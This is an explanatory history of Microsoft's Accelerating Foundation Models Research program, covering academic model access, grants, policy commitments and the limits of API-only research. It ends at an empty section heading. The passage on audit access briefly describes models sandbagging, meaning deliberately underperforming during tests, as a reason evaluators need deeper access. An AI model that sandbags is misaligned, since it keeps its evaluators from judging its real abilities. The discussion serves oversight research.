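# Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research program: its founding and 2023 launch

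## Academic access to Microsoft's and OpenAI's language models before April 2023

Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR) was a Microsoft Research program that gave university researchers access to GPT-4 and other large AI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft says the program began in April 2023. The company included it in its AI policy commitments that May and July, and opened it to applicants worldwide in August. AFMR followed a smaller program, the Microsoft Turing Academic Program (MS-TAP), through which selected academics had worked with Microsoft's own language models since 2021.

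### Foundation models and who could run them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which learns from very large collections of text and can then write, summarize, translate or produce computer code. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023, is a foundation model, and Smith (2023) calls it one in *Governing AI*.

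A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. A company can keep the weights private and still sell API access, which lets users send inputs to the model over a network and receive its outputs. API users mostly steer a model by prompting, which means putting instructions or examples in the input and does not change the weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, but the company keeps the altered weights.

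Researchers can measure what a model writes by prompting it, but to find out why it writes that, or to test a fix, they usually need to read or change its weights.

Few universities could do that with the largest models. Horvitz and Tiwary wrote in *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft's Turing Academic Program* that the data and computing power needed to build and experiment with them are "often beyond the reach of university-based teams". The biggest model that Microsoft shared through MS-TAP had 530 billion weights, which fill about 1,060 gigabytes in a common storage format that uses two bytes for each. A leading data-center processor of the time held 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory needed 14 of them to load the model. Fine-tuning by the usual methods takes several times as much memory, because the software must also store a pending correction for every weight and a running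 record of past corrections. Training a model of that size from scratch takes hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks. Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in May 2023 that scientific inquiry could suffer unless academics obtained substantially more computing power.

Money alone would not have given academics full access to OpenAI's main models, because the company did not release their weights. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3* noted that users could run Meta's model on their own servers, while GPT-3 was available only through the cloud. A university with enough hardware could therefore study a large model on its own terms, but it needed a company's permission to study the models that the public was using.

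### The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

When GPT-4 appeared, the two companies that could give that permission were OpenAI, whose API academics had used for years, and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had begun selling OpenAI's models in November 2021 through its own cloud product, the Azure OpenAI Service (now "Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models").

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service was at first open by invitation only. In May 2022 the company began letting businesses apply, but it vetted them and required them to have people check the output before publishing it, TechTarget reported. The service became generally available on January 16, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023). Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access to large advanced AI* explained that developers still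 had to apply and describe their intended use, and it quoted customers such as KPMG and Al Jazeera. Microsoft also filtered everything that went into and came out of the models. This made sense for a business product, but a researcher studying how often a model produced hateful text would have been measuring the filter as well.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was also growing. A week before the Azure OpenAI Service became generally available, the news site Semafor had reported talks on a $10 billion investment that would value OpenAI at $29 billion, as insideHPC's *Microsoft Announces GA of Azure OpenAI Service, ChatGPT on Way* (2023) noted. On January 23, the two companies announced an extended partnership and a new investment in the billions. They did not publish the exact sum, so the $10 billion figure comes from the press. GPT-4 reached the Azure OpenAI Service on March 21, 2023, as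 a preview for approved applicants, and Microsoft could then offer academics the strongest public model of the day on its own cloud.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their partnership. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, with Azure still the primary one. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

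### The Microsoft Turing Academic Program

Microsoft's first attempt to bring academics to its large language models did not involve OpenAI. "Turing" was the name of the company's own family of models, and Microsoft (2021) created the web page for MS-TAP on March 5, 2021. The program offered "leading academics and researchers" what the company called a private preview: they could work with Turing models before any general release. Microsoft set three goals for it:

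- to stimulate research on how the models behave when people apply them to varied tasks;
- to find unintended outcomes, and to establish how many types there are and how severe;
- to develop practices and tools that reduce the harm.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said on the program's page that large language models could produce "offensive, biased, and costly output" and that the company needed to understand this better. Saurabh Tiwary, the vice president who ran the Turing group, said the models were reaching a large part of the population through Microsoft's products and that he expected the collaborations to benefit the company as well as the research community.

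The first phase of MS-TAP used the Turing Natural Language Representation model, which turns a passage of text into numbers that other software can use to sort, search or compare passages. The second phase used larger models, mainly the Turing Natural Language Generation model, which has 530 billion weights and writes text. Participants also received computing time on Azure. Horvitz and Tiwary counted five projects at six universities in the first phase and nine projects at seven universities in the second.

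| Phase | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco | Extracting data from medical notes |
| 1 | Brown | Effect of biased wording in prompts |
| 1 | EPFL (Lausanne) | Making models more robust on unfamiliar data |
| 1 | Georgia Tech | Measuring and reducing social bias |
| 1 | Washington | Toxicity, factuality and memory |
| 2 | Carnegie Mellon | Dialog systems |
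| 2 | Carnegie Mellon | Teaching robots through language and demonstration |
| 2 | EPFL | Effect of the method for choosing each next word |
| 2 | Harvard | Electronic health records |
| 2 | Harvard | Reasoning with intermediate steps |
| 2 | MIT | Cheaper training and fine-tuning |
| 2 | Mila (Quebec) | Machine-written summaries |
| 2 | Michigan | Transparency and interpretability |
| 2 | Stanford | A broad benchmark for language models |

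Brown's project, led by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, started from the observation that small choices of wording convey an author's opinion. For example, writing that a minister "claimed" something, rather than "said" it, hints at doubt. Pavlick's team proposed to put such markers, including hedges and subjective intensifiers, into prompts and test whether the passages a model then wrote differed measurably. If they did, the team would work out which markers made the model's bias worse and look for ways to counter them. The question matters in practice because ordinary users bias a model's answers without meaning to. The experiment needs little more than prompting, so in principle a researcher could run it over an API.

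The University of Washington plan, led by principal investigators Yejin Choi and Noah Smith (the faculty members in charge of the funded project), required more. It started from the fact that language models could produce toxic and false statements as fluently as a person. One line of work aimed to reduce toxic output and help readers tell machine-written text from human text. The other examined how models separate real events from invented ones, and whether it is better to give a model new knowledge by fine-tuning it or by including the information in the input. The first-phase team at EPFL went further, proposing to continue training existing models so that they would rely less on accidental patterns in their data. This kind of training changes a model's weights, so a service that only returned answers to prompts could not have supported it.

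The models' size was an obstacle even for researchers with privileged access. In their proposal, MIT's researchers wrote that such models were difficult to fine-tune, "let alone deploy to real-world applications". One result of their work was SmoothQuant, a method for storing a model's numbers in a more compact form after training. At one byte per weight instead of two, the 530-billion-weight model would need about 530 gigabytes and fit on seven of the processors described above instead of 14.

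Microsoft's employees took part in the research as well as hosting it. Microsoft listed Tiwary, Ali Alvi and Dean Carignan, who worked in the chief scientist's office, on all five first-phase projects. Academics who wanted to change a very large model could hardly have managed without their help. But this meant that people from the company that built the models were helping to study their flaws, which an outside auditor would not accept. Microsoft never presented MS-TAP as an audit, and one of the program's declared purposes was to improve future models.

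The program listed only 12 universities across both phases, ten of them in the United States and nearly all of them already strong in the field. It held no public competition with published terms of the kind AFMR later ran. Horvitz and Tiwary gave interested laboratories an email address instead.

Microsoft held an online workshop for the participating universities on October 21, 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Part of its stated purpose was to discuss how to make "AI models by Microsoft" more accessible to academics in an accountable and responsible way. Horvitz moderated a panel titled "Toward a Healthy Research Ecosystem for Large Language Models". The panelists were Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research in computing; Percy Liang of Stanford; and Tiwary and Ahmed Awadallah of Microsoft. Liang led Stanford's MS-TAP project and also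 held a research post at Microsoft, so Gianchandani was the only panelist with no stake in the program. Horvitz and Tiwary later described the need to expand access to large language models as a key part of the discussion.

All of this concerned Microsoft's own models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, the month after the workshop, the Turing models were no longer the ones academics most wanted to study. Microsoft has since noted on the MS-TAP page that the program has ended, but did not say when.

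### The withdrawal of Codex

On Monday, March 20, 2023, days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI told researchers and other users of the Codex API that it would stop supporting the model on Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code, which OpenAI had offered since 2021 as a free, limited beta. (The company has since reused the name for other products.) In the notice, which a user posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI said that its newer GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding tasks and encouraged all customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

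Researchers objected that a better model was no substitute. To check a published result, a second team needs the exact model that the first team used. If the check fails on a newer one, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* made this argument and tried to estimate how many papers were affected. Its search of computer science preprints written after August 2021 found 96 with "Codex" in the abstract. The post called this a likely undercount because it left out papers in other venues and papers still in draft. The figure could also be an overcount, because a paper can mention a model without depending on it. The post also referred to "hundreds" of irreproducible papers, which was more than it had counted.

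OpenAI argued that it had never promised to keep Codex available. Its spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been free, in beta and subject to heavy rate limits from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). This is a reasonable defense, but it does little to help scientists who had already published results based on Codex. Software developers were also uneasy. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison (2023) called the decision "a major strategic misstep" because three days' notice made people less confident about building on OpenAI's platform.

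The protest partly worked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would keep Codex running for researchers and wrote that it had not realized how much people liked the model. OpenAI kept that promise for at least some months, since it was still repairing an outage of the main Codex model on June 2 (OpenAI, *Outage on code-davinci-002*, 2023). But researchers now had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and the company offered access only "for a limited period of time". AI Snake Oil added that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models, including GPT-4, for only three months.

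Microsoft, which sold the same Codex model on Azure, retired it much more gradually. It closed the model to new deployments on July 6, 2023 and let existing ones run until July 5, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Researchers who used Codex through Azure had a year to finish or repeat an experiment, while OpenAI had first allowed three days. Microsoft still controlled the model's weights and decided when to retire it.

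OpenAI has since lengthened its notice periods. Under the policy in its *Deprecations*, it now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, though it may still retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also still removes older models from its API. On March 26, 2026, it removed the original version of GPT-4, which was current when AFMR began.

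## The pilot and the policy promises, April to July 2023

GPT-4 had been on Azure for only a few weeks when Microsoft began offering it to academics. Microsoft Research launched AFMR in April 2023, according to Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’*, a feature article from March 2024. That date is the company's own, given almost a year later, but Microsoft had already mentioned the program in a policy paper on May 25, 2023, so AFMR cannot have started much after April.

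| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Microsoft Research starts AFMR with a small pilot, by its later account |
| May 25 | Microsoft promises wider academic access in *Governing AI* |
| July 19 | Microsoft dates its list of 14 voluntary AI commitments |
| July 21 | Microsoft and the White House announce their commitments; Microsoft creates the AFMR web page |
| August 24 | Microsoft opens the first public call for proposals |

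### Three possible launch dates

AFMR's "launch" in 2023 may refer to the start of the work in April, the program getting a public web page in July, or the opening of applications to any university in August. The August date comes from Microsoft's call, *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023). McKay reported the launch as news in *Microsoft's New Initiative to Accelerate Foundation AI Model Research*, after the first proposals had arrived, and placed the pilot "over the summer".

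The July date comes from the record behind the program's web page, Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023). Microsoft created the page at 10:06 a.m. Seattle time on July 21, the day of the White House announcement. It has since saved more than 200 revisions, some as late as December 2025, so the current text is poor evidence of what visitors read that July. The header image is still labeled "Foundation Models Academic Research", which was probably an earlier name for the program.

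In a March 2025 episode of the Microsoft podcast *Ideas* with Huizinga, Viegas and colleagues, the host gave a fourth date for the start of AFMR. She said it had begun "a little more than a year ago" with a pilot on health, which would be early 2024. She may have been thinking of the grants for Minority Serving Institutions that Microsoft announced then.

### Why Microsoft started it

Evelyne Viegas, a computational linguist who had worked at Microsoft since 2000, gave the fullest explanation in Microsoft Research's blog post *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*. She said ChatGPT excited her at first, but she then began to worry about "a potential lack of access to this resource outside of industry", which could hold up academic work.

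Microsoft had this worry before ChatGPT existed, and Horvitz and Tiwary had given it as the reason for MS-TAP. According to Viegas, MS-TAP could not grow. In her conversation with Huizinga and colleagues, she said that serving many researchers at once required a platform such as Azure, with security, privacy and confidentiality built in. AFMR researchers could use the same cloud service as Microsoft's business customers.

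Microsoft also expected to learn something. Viegas told Microsoft's feature writer that academics' different viewpoints "could shape what we're doing".

Microsoft Research set three goals for the program:

- to align AI with "shared human goals, values, and preferences";
- to improve how people interact with AI, including their trust in it, their creativity and productivity, and unequal access to the technology;
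- to speed up discovery in the natural sciences, for example by using models to generate hypotheses and data.

In its calls for proposals the company replaced the second goal with "advancing beneficial applications of AI", which could cover nearly any useful project.

"Align" was also a broad term. In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. On its web page, Microsoft Research used the word for work on safety, robustness, sustainability, responsibility and transparency, and for new ways of evaluating what models can do. UBC ARC's *Microsoft accepting proposals for Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023), a notice to University of British Columbia researchers, listed robustness, sustainability, transparency and "trustfulness" as examples. A proposal could therefore count as alignment research even if it had little to do with whether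 a model pursues the intended aims.

Microsoft said in its 2024 annual report, excerpted in Microsoft Research's *News & features*, that it had made grants to "hundreds of projects in AI safety and alignment research", scientific discovery and beneficial applications. The figure combines all three goals, so it does not show how many projects concerned safety.

### The pilot projects

For the pilot, a team at Microsoft Research gave what it called "a small number of participants" access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and to OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers. Microsoft Research described four of the projects:

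- The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) built a chatbot on GPT-4 to help students revise essays in their English courses.
- Stanford University adapted language models to summarize reports for radiologists.
- North Carolina A&T State University worked on a traffic-monitoring system, using data from drones to fine-tune models that analyze video and estimate traffic conditions.
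- Harvard University developed a chat application for questioning the astronomy literature, with GPT-4 reading the papers as part of its input.

Harvard's method was a form of prompting, so API access was enough. Stanford's plan included further training on medical text, which Azure did not offer for GPT-4, so the team needed other models for that part.

All four projects applied a model to another field, and none set out to find faults in one. Other participants may have studied the models themselves, since Microsoft offered these projects as examples and listed "understanding general AI" among the pilot's topics. But the four it chose to publicize fit the second and third goals better than the first.

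### Who led the program

Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, announced AFMR. In a statement on the program's page, he said the company wanted a global network of researchers "as diverse as the challenges we face". Because Microsoft revised the page often, the statement cannot be dated exactly, but McKay quoted from it soon after the first call, so Lee had made it by then.

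Viegas spoke for the program from then on, as senior director of research engagement in the blog post about the pilot, as senior director of "Research Catalyst" in March 2024 and as technical advisor by March 2025. Her official biography, Microsoft Research's *Evelyne Viegas*, credits her with developing the global research network "with her team", which makes her the closest the program has to a named founder.

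No formally named head of AFMR is on record. Microsoft gave a group email address as the contact on the program's page and left the field for associated researchers empty in the page's record.

Microsoft Research shared some of the work on AFMR with a team in the company's legal and policy department. In April 2024, that team presented the grants for Minority Serving Institutions as part of its own work in a set of slides, Microsoft's *Innovation + Society* (2024). The team listed "advocacy and policy" among its focus areas, along with wider access to research resources. By then AFMR supported Microsoft's policy work as well as its research, a connection that dated back to the program's second month.

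### The accountability argument

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the public case for academic access in *Governing AI*, a paper published on May 25, 2023. The paper made five policy proposals, the fourth of which was to promote transparency and "ensure academic and nonprofit access to AI".

Part of the case for giving academics access was the cost of computing power. Smith compared the universities' position with OpenAI's in 2019, when it had turned to Microsoft for the same reason. The other part was that companies were building models that affected the public, and the public needed academics to analyze how those models behaved, so access would provide oversight as well as subsidize science.

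The argument depends on academics being independent of the companies whose models they study. A company that decides who gets access can weaken that independence by preferring proposals that suit it, even if it never interferes in the research. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) raised this objection in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, after interviewing researchers and reviewing the practices of six AI developers. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can therefore favor research that matches their own priorities or is "less commercially threatening". Their review covered OpenAI, whose models AFMR supplied, but not Microsoft, so it is evidence of a risk in programs like AFMR, not of a fault in AFMR's own selection.

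API access also limits what academics can check. Smith promised only "API-based access", and he noted in the same paper that many experts thought keeping model weights secret was essential for security. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often lacked access to base models, which have not yet been trained to behave as products, and to components such as filters. Microsoft had such filters on Azure.

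But the same two authors also gave reasons to value a program like AFMR. They found that the cost of thorough testing excluded some researchers, and their first recommendation to companies was to subsidize API access. For policymakers, they recommended a program in which an independent body mediates between companies and researchers. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required companies to give outside researchers access, so any such program was voluntary.

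### The July commitments

Microsoft (2023) repeated the promise in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, dated July 19. Commitment 11 was to increase investment in academic research programs so that outsiders could use Microsoft's foundation models and the Azure OpenAI Service "to undertake research and validate findings". The explanation below it nearly matched the one in Smith's paper word for word. In it, Microsoft named MS-TAP and AFMR as the successes it would build on and promised to include researchers at Minority Serving Institutions.

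Microsoft gave no sum, starting level or deadline. Outsiders could see that it was funding academics, and the August call five weeks later was a clear step in that direction, but they could not check whether investment had risen or by how much. Microsoft had not yet committed to working with others on rules of good practice for academics who study highly capable models, saying only that it "would welcome the opportunity to commit" to doing so.

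Two days later the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing by outside experts before a model's release and help for outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* endorsed all of the commitments and added more of the company's own, including support for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

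### Microsoft and the National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is a US government plan to give academics shared computing power, data and models. Under a 2020 law, the National Science Foundation convened a task force to design it, and the task force published its final report in January 2023. The main advantage of such a scheme for accountability is that a public agency, rather than the company supplying the models, decides which researchers get them.

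In his May paper Smith supported NAIRR and proposed opening it to universities in allied countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. He also said Microsoft would explore joining a pilot. By July, when this became commitment 12, Microsoft was in discussions with the foundation's technology directorate. The company said its participation would include "facilitating independent academic research relating to the safety of AI systems", whereas commitment 11 promised access for research in general.

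The pilot opened on January 24, 2024. In Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation*, the company pledged $20 million in Azure credits, which are prepaid allowances that researchers can spend only on Microsoft's cloud. It also offered:

- access to leading models, including OpenAI's;
- tools for studying fairness, reliability and privacy;
- computing that meets US privacy rules for health data;
- software for scientific discovery;
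- work with Microsoft's own scientists and engineers.

Microsoft presented the pledge as a continuation of MS-TAP and AFMR. The $20 million was large by AFMR's standards. It would have paid for 1,000 grants of $20,000 in credits, the most AFMR offered any project in its first public call. The pledge was not in cash, though, and Microsoft sets the price of its own cloud, which costs it less to supply than customers pay.

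At least some of this support reached researchers. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on an open language model, researchers at the nonprofit institute Ai2 thanked the NAIRR pilot and Microsoft Azure for "inference credits", which pay for running models. They did not say how much credit they received.

### Did the White House commitments shape AFMR?

In March 2024, Viegas told Microsoft's feature writer that the company had also designed AFMR to support the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had drafted.

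The dates suggest that the pilot was not a response to the White House commitments. It began in April, before Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on May 4 to discuss AI risks, and the White House did not announce the commitments until July 21. In the blog post about the pilot, Viegas gave a different reason, citing ChatGPT and academics' lack of access, and did not mention the White House. Microsoft may have known earlier what the administration wanted, but nothing on record shows that it did.

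Her remark fits the larger program much better. By May 25 Microsoft was making promises to the administration, and Smith described several of the measures in his paper as a response to "a recent White House meeting". The same paper set out the plan for wider academic access, including API access and a place for Minority Serving Institutions, three months before the first public call. Microsoft reused that text in its July list with few changes. So Microsoft, rather than the administration, wrote commitment 11, and based it on a program it was already running.

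Smith called AFMR a "success" in May, but if the program started in April, it was only 25 to 54 days old. Months later, after the first public call had closed, Microsoft Research wrote that the pilot research was "still underway". Smith could have meant that academics wanted the models and that the arrangements worked, but he could not yet have had much research to point to. At that stage, AFMR helped Microsoft in Washington mainly by showing that the company had already begun to do what it was promising.

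NNPA's *Zhao will use 50000 grant for collaborative AI research*, about an AFMR grant at Alabama A&M University, later described the program as part of Microsoft's pledge to support President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden signed that order on October 30, 2023, about six months after the pilot began.

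## The first calls for proposals, August to November 2023

Microsoft's first public call for AFMR proposals opened on August 24, 2023, and closed at midnight Pacific time on September 12. Microsoft planned to notify applicants on September 22, and the winners would have until the end of January 2024 to do their research.

### Who could apply

Microsoft's *How to apply* (2023) set three eligibility rules:

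- The principal investigator had to be a full-time faculty member at a degree-granting college or university.
- The work had to be academic and non-commercial.
- The project had to fit the uses that Microsoft had approved for the Azure OpenAI Service.

Under the first rule, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and staff of independent institutes could not lead a project. The third rule limited academics to a list of uses that Microsoft had written for its cloud customers in general.

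Applicants gave their name, university and title, and wrote a one-to-two-page summary in English covering the project's goals, scope, use of resources, expected outcomes and potential impact. Microsoft did not ask for a budget, a résumé or an ethics statement.

Microsoft Research suggested 13 research questions, grouped under the program's three goals. Some invited critical work on topics such as how to evaluate foundation models, how to reduce bias and misinformation, and how language models affect people's thinking and emotions. Others concerned applications, such as using models to generate scientific hypotheses.

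### What a grant included

A project could receive up to $20,000 in Azure credits, which expired on January 31, 2024. Microsoft Research also listed models and services that it "may" provide, so it did not guarantee all of them to every project.

| Resource | Use |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompting only |
| GPT-3 models | Prompting and fine-tuning |
| Codex | Interpreting and writing computer code |
| Embedding models | Comparing and searching texts |
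| DALL-E 2 | Making images from written descriptions |
| Llama 2 and other openly released models | Research on models whose weights are available |
| Other Azure AI services | Speech, vision, decision-making and translation |

Codex was an odd offering because Microsoft had already closed it to new deployments. A researcher not yet using it on Azure would have needed an exception.

The credits went a long way for ordinary prompting. Azure charged for GPT-4 by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023), the standard version cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output from April 1, 2023. Suppose a researcher sent prompts of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) and received answers of 500 tokens:

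- Input: 1,000 tokens × $0.03 per 1,000 = $0.03
- Output: 500 tokens × $0.06 per 1,000 = $0.03
- Total per request: $0.06
- Requests for $20,000: $20,000 ÷ $0.06 = about 333,000

That is about 2,500 requests a day from September 22 to January 31. A test with 10,000 questions would cost $600, and the team could run it 33 times.

Long documents used up the credits much faster. A second version of GPT-4 accepted about 32,000 tokens at once, enough for two or three scientific papers, but cost twice as much per token. A request with 30,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost $1.92, so $20,000 in credits covered about 10,400 of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was cheap enough that the same credits would have covered eight million of the shorter requests.

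For many projects, time was probably a tighter limit than money. Researchers had a little over four months to use their credits, most of it during the teaching term. Journal reviewers often ask for further experiments months after a paper is submitted, and by then the credits would have expired.

### The conditions

Anyone who submitted a proposal accepted Microsoft's conditions. Microsoft reviewed proposals internally, at its "sole discretion", and could ask applicants for clarification but gave no feedback. It did not promise confidentiality and told applicants to leave out anything proprietary or sensitive. It could also use their names, likenesses and proposals to publicize AFMR. Grant recipients had to open an Azure subscription with a university email address and accept Azure's general terms, additional terms for the OpenAI models, and the Azure OpenAI code of conduct.

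These terms favored Microsoft. Public funding agencies normally keep proposals confidential because they contain unpublished ideas, and Microsoft employs researchers in many of the same fields as the applicants. Without feedback, rejected applicants could not tell whether reviewers thought the science was weak or didn't want the topic studied. But none of the five conditions gave Microsoft the right to approve or delay publications, which would have threatened independent research more seriously.

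### The response

Microsoft Research said the company received close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries. This suggests that far more academics wanted access than MS-TAP had served, and that they were willing to accept the conditions.

Viegas said the proposals came from computer science, the social and natural sciences, the humanities, medicine and music. When Microsoft announced the response, it did not say how many proposals it had accepted. If it had funded 400 projects at the maximum, the credits would have been worth $8 million at list prices.

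Some universities reported their grants independently. The University of Illinois Chicago confirmed in *Mohan Zalake receives support from Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) initiative* that Zalake would receive model access and $20,000 in credits to study AI "digital twins" of doctors in patient care.

### Grants for Minority Serving Institutions

That fall Microsoft held a separate call for Minority Serving Institutions, with a deadline of November 30. It offered them the same $20,000 in credits, plus $50,000 in unrestricted funding. The research period was longer, from January to June 2024, and Microsoft planned to bring the recipients to its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, later that year to present their work.

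Unlike Azure credits, the grant's unrestricted cash could pay a student or release a professor from teaching. Researchers at universities with small research budgets may need that help before they can use free computing.

On January 30, 2024, Microsoft's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* named ten recipients at eight institutions. Microsoft described the program as a pilot for historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions.

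| Recipient | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cesar Torres | Texas at Arlington | Helping people make creative decisions |
| Junzhou Huang | Texas at Arlington | Predicting survival from pathology images and medical text |
| Nikita Soni | Illinois Chicago | Visual storytelling tools for children |
| Pedram Rooshenas | Illinois Chicago | A teaching assistant for computer science courses |
| Muhammed Idris | Morehouse School of Medicine | Culturally suitable communication about cancer |
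| Kinnis Gosha | Morehouse College | Evaluating AI systems that assess work performance |
| Hajar Homayouni | San Diego State | Artificial medical data that protects privacy |
| Davi Valerio de Queiroz Rodrigues | Texas at El Paso | Connecting language models with wireless sensing |
| Amr Magdy | UC Riverside | Image analysis on cameras |
| Xiang (Susie) Zhao | Alabama A&M | Environmental justice in disaster recovery and city planning |

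The ten grants were $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000 in cash. NNPA reported a $50,000 grant to Zhao, who planned to involve students and work with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Judging by their titles, most of these projects applied AI to a practical problem, as the publicized pilot projects had. Gosha's project came closest to testing AI systems. Microsoft put Zhao's under "Responsible AI", although it was about using models in planning rather than flaws in the models.

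### What researchers can study through an API

How far AFMR let academics "validate findings", as Microsoft had promised in July, depended on the kind of access they had.

API access is a form of black-box access, in which a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also see the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output.

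Black-box access is enough to measure a model's behavior. A researcher can ask GPT-4 the same medical question in 20 languages and count the wrong answers, or compare the advice it gives to men and women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages: the same tests work on any model, auditors can repeat queries easily, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

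It is much harder to show through an API that a model will not do something. A tester who finds no dangerous answers may simply not have found the right prompt. With gradients, the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors need white-box access. As Harrington and Vermeulen summarize their argument, auditors may also need records of how the company trained and tested the model. AFMR provided neither white-box access nor these records for GPT-4.

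More capable models have added another reason for deeper access. A model may "sandbag", or perform below its real ability during a test, and an outsider who sees only its answers may not notice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with white-box access at the highest. Evaluators at that level could examine activations or fine-tune a model in unusual ways to bring out hidden abilities. The paper calls this level "more experimental" but considers the second level feasible for companies today. The proposals cover tests of dangerous capabilities, which require deeper access than most AFMR projects did.

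Researchers also can't inspect a model's training data through an API. Harrington and Vermeulen cite audits that found racist material and images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open collection of images and captions used to train some image models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done a comparable audit of GPT-4's data through AFMR. Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading companies keep their training data private for legal and competitive reasons.

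Another weakness is that the provider can change or retire the model, as OpenAI did with Codex that March. In mid-2023 Microsoft added a second version of GPT-4, labeled 0613, so scientists had to record which version produced a result. Recording the version may not be enough, because a company can change the software around a model without changing the model itself. Harrington and Vermeulen cite DALL-E and Google's Gemini, which added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse.

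### Access between an API and the weights

Some researchers favor structured access, in which a company gives approved researchers more than its public API does but keeps control of the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal by Bucknall and Trager for a research API with five features:

- information about the model's size, training and version;
- the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and control over how it chooses among them;
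- stable versions, so that others can repeat a study;
- fine-tuning;
- access to related models of different sizes.

AFMR's offer only partly met this standard. It included fine-tuning for GPT-3 but not GPT-4, and in the call Microsoft promised no stable versions beyond what Azure customers received.

Another proposal, by Trask and colleagues, would let outsiders run code on a model they never see. An auditor first writes and tests the code on a mock system with mock data. The company then runs it on the real system and returns the results. This protects the weights, though the auditor must still trust the company to run the code faithfully.

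### Legal protection

Safety researchers often try to make a model produce what its terms of service forbid, to test whether its safeguards work. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that these researchers can look the same as malicious users to the company. They cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research.

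Researchers may also face legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and companies can sue under it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and the Justice Department has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research. Harrington and Vermeulen think prompting a model through an authorized account is arguably only a breach of contract, but they conclude that the uncertainty still discourages research.

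Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans in advance, so that a company can check a flagged account against them before closing it. AFMR already had much of what this would require, because Microsoft knew each researcher's name, university and research plan. But the program's published conditions did not exempt safety testing from the code of conduct, and they included no promise of protection from suspension or legal action.

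### The case for API access

For most applicants, API access was probably more useful than the model's weights would have been. A historian or a physician could send prompts to GPT-4 from a laptop, without the processors and engineers needed to run a very large model. Few of the scholars outside computer science whom Viegas welcomed could have taken part if AFMR had required applicants to run such models themselves.

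API access is also safer for the company and perhaps for the public. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company cannot withdraw the model or stop that person from removing its safeguards. With an API, the company can block an abusive user and fix a fault for everyone at once.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend testing a deployed model's safety through the ordinary commercial API, because a company might supply researchers with a slightly different model through a special service. AFMR used the ordinary Azure service, including its filters, so academics' tests could show what business customers would encounter.

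### What Llama 2 changed

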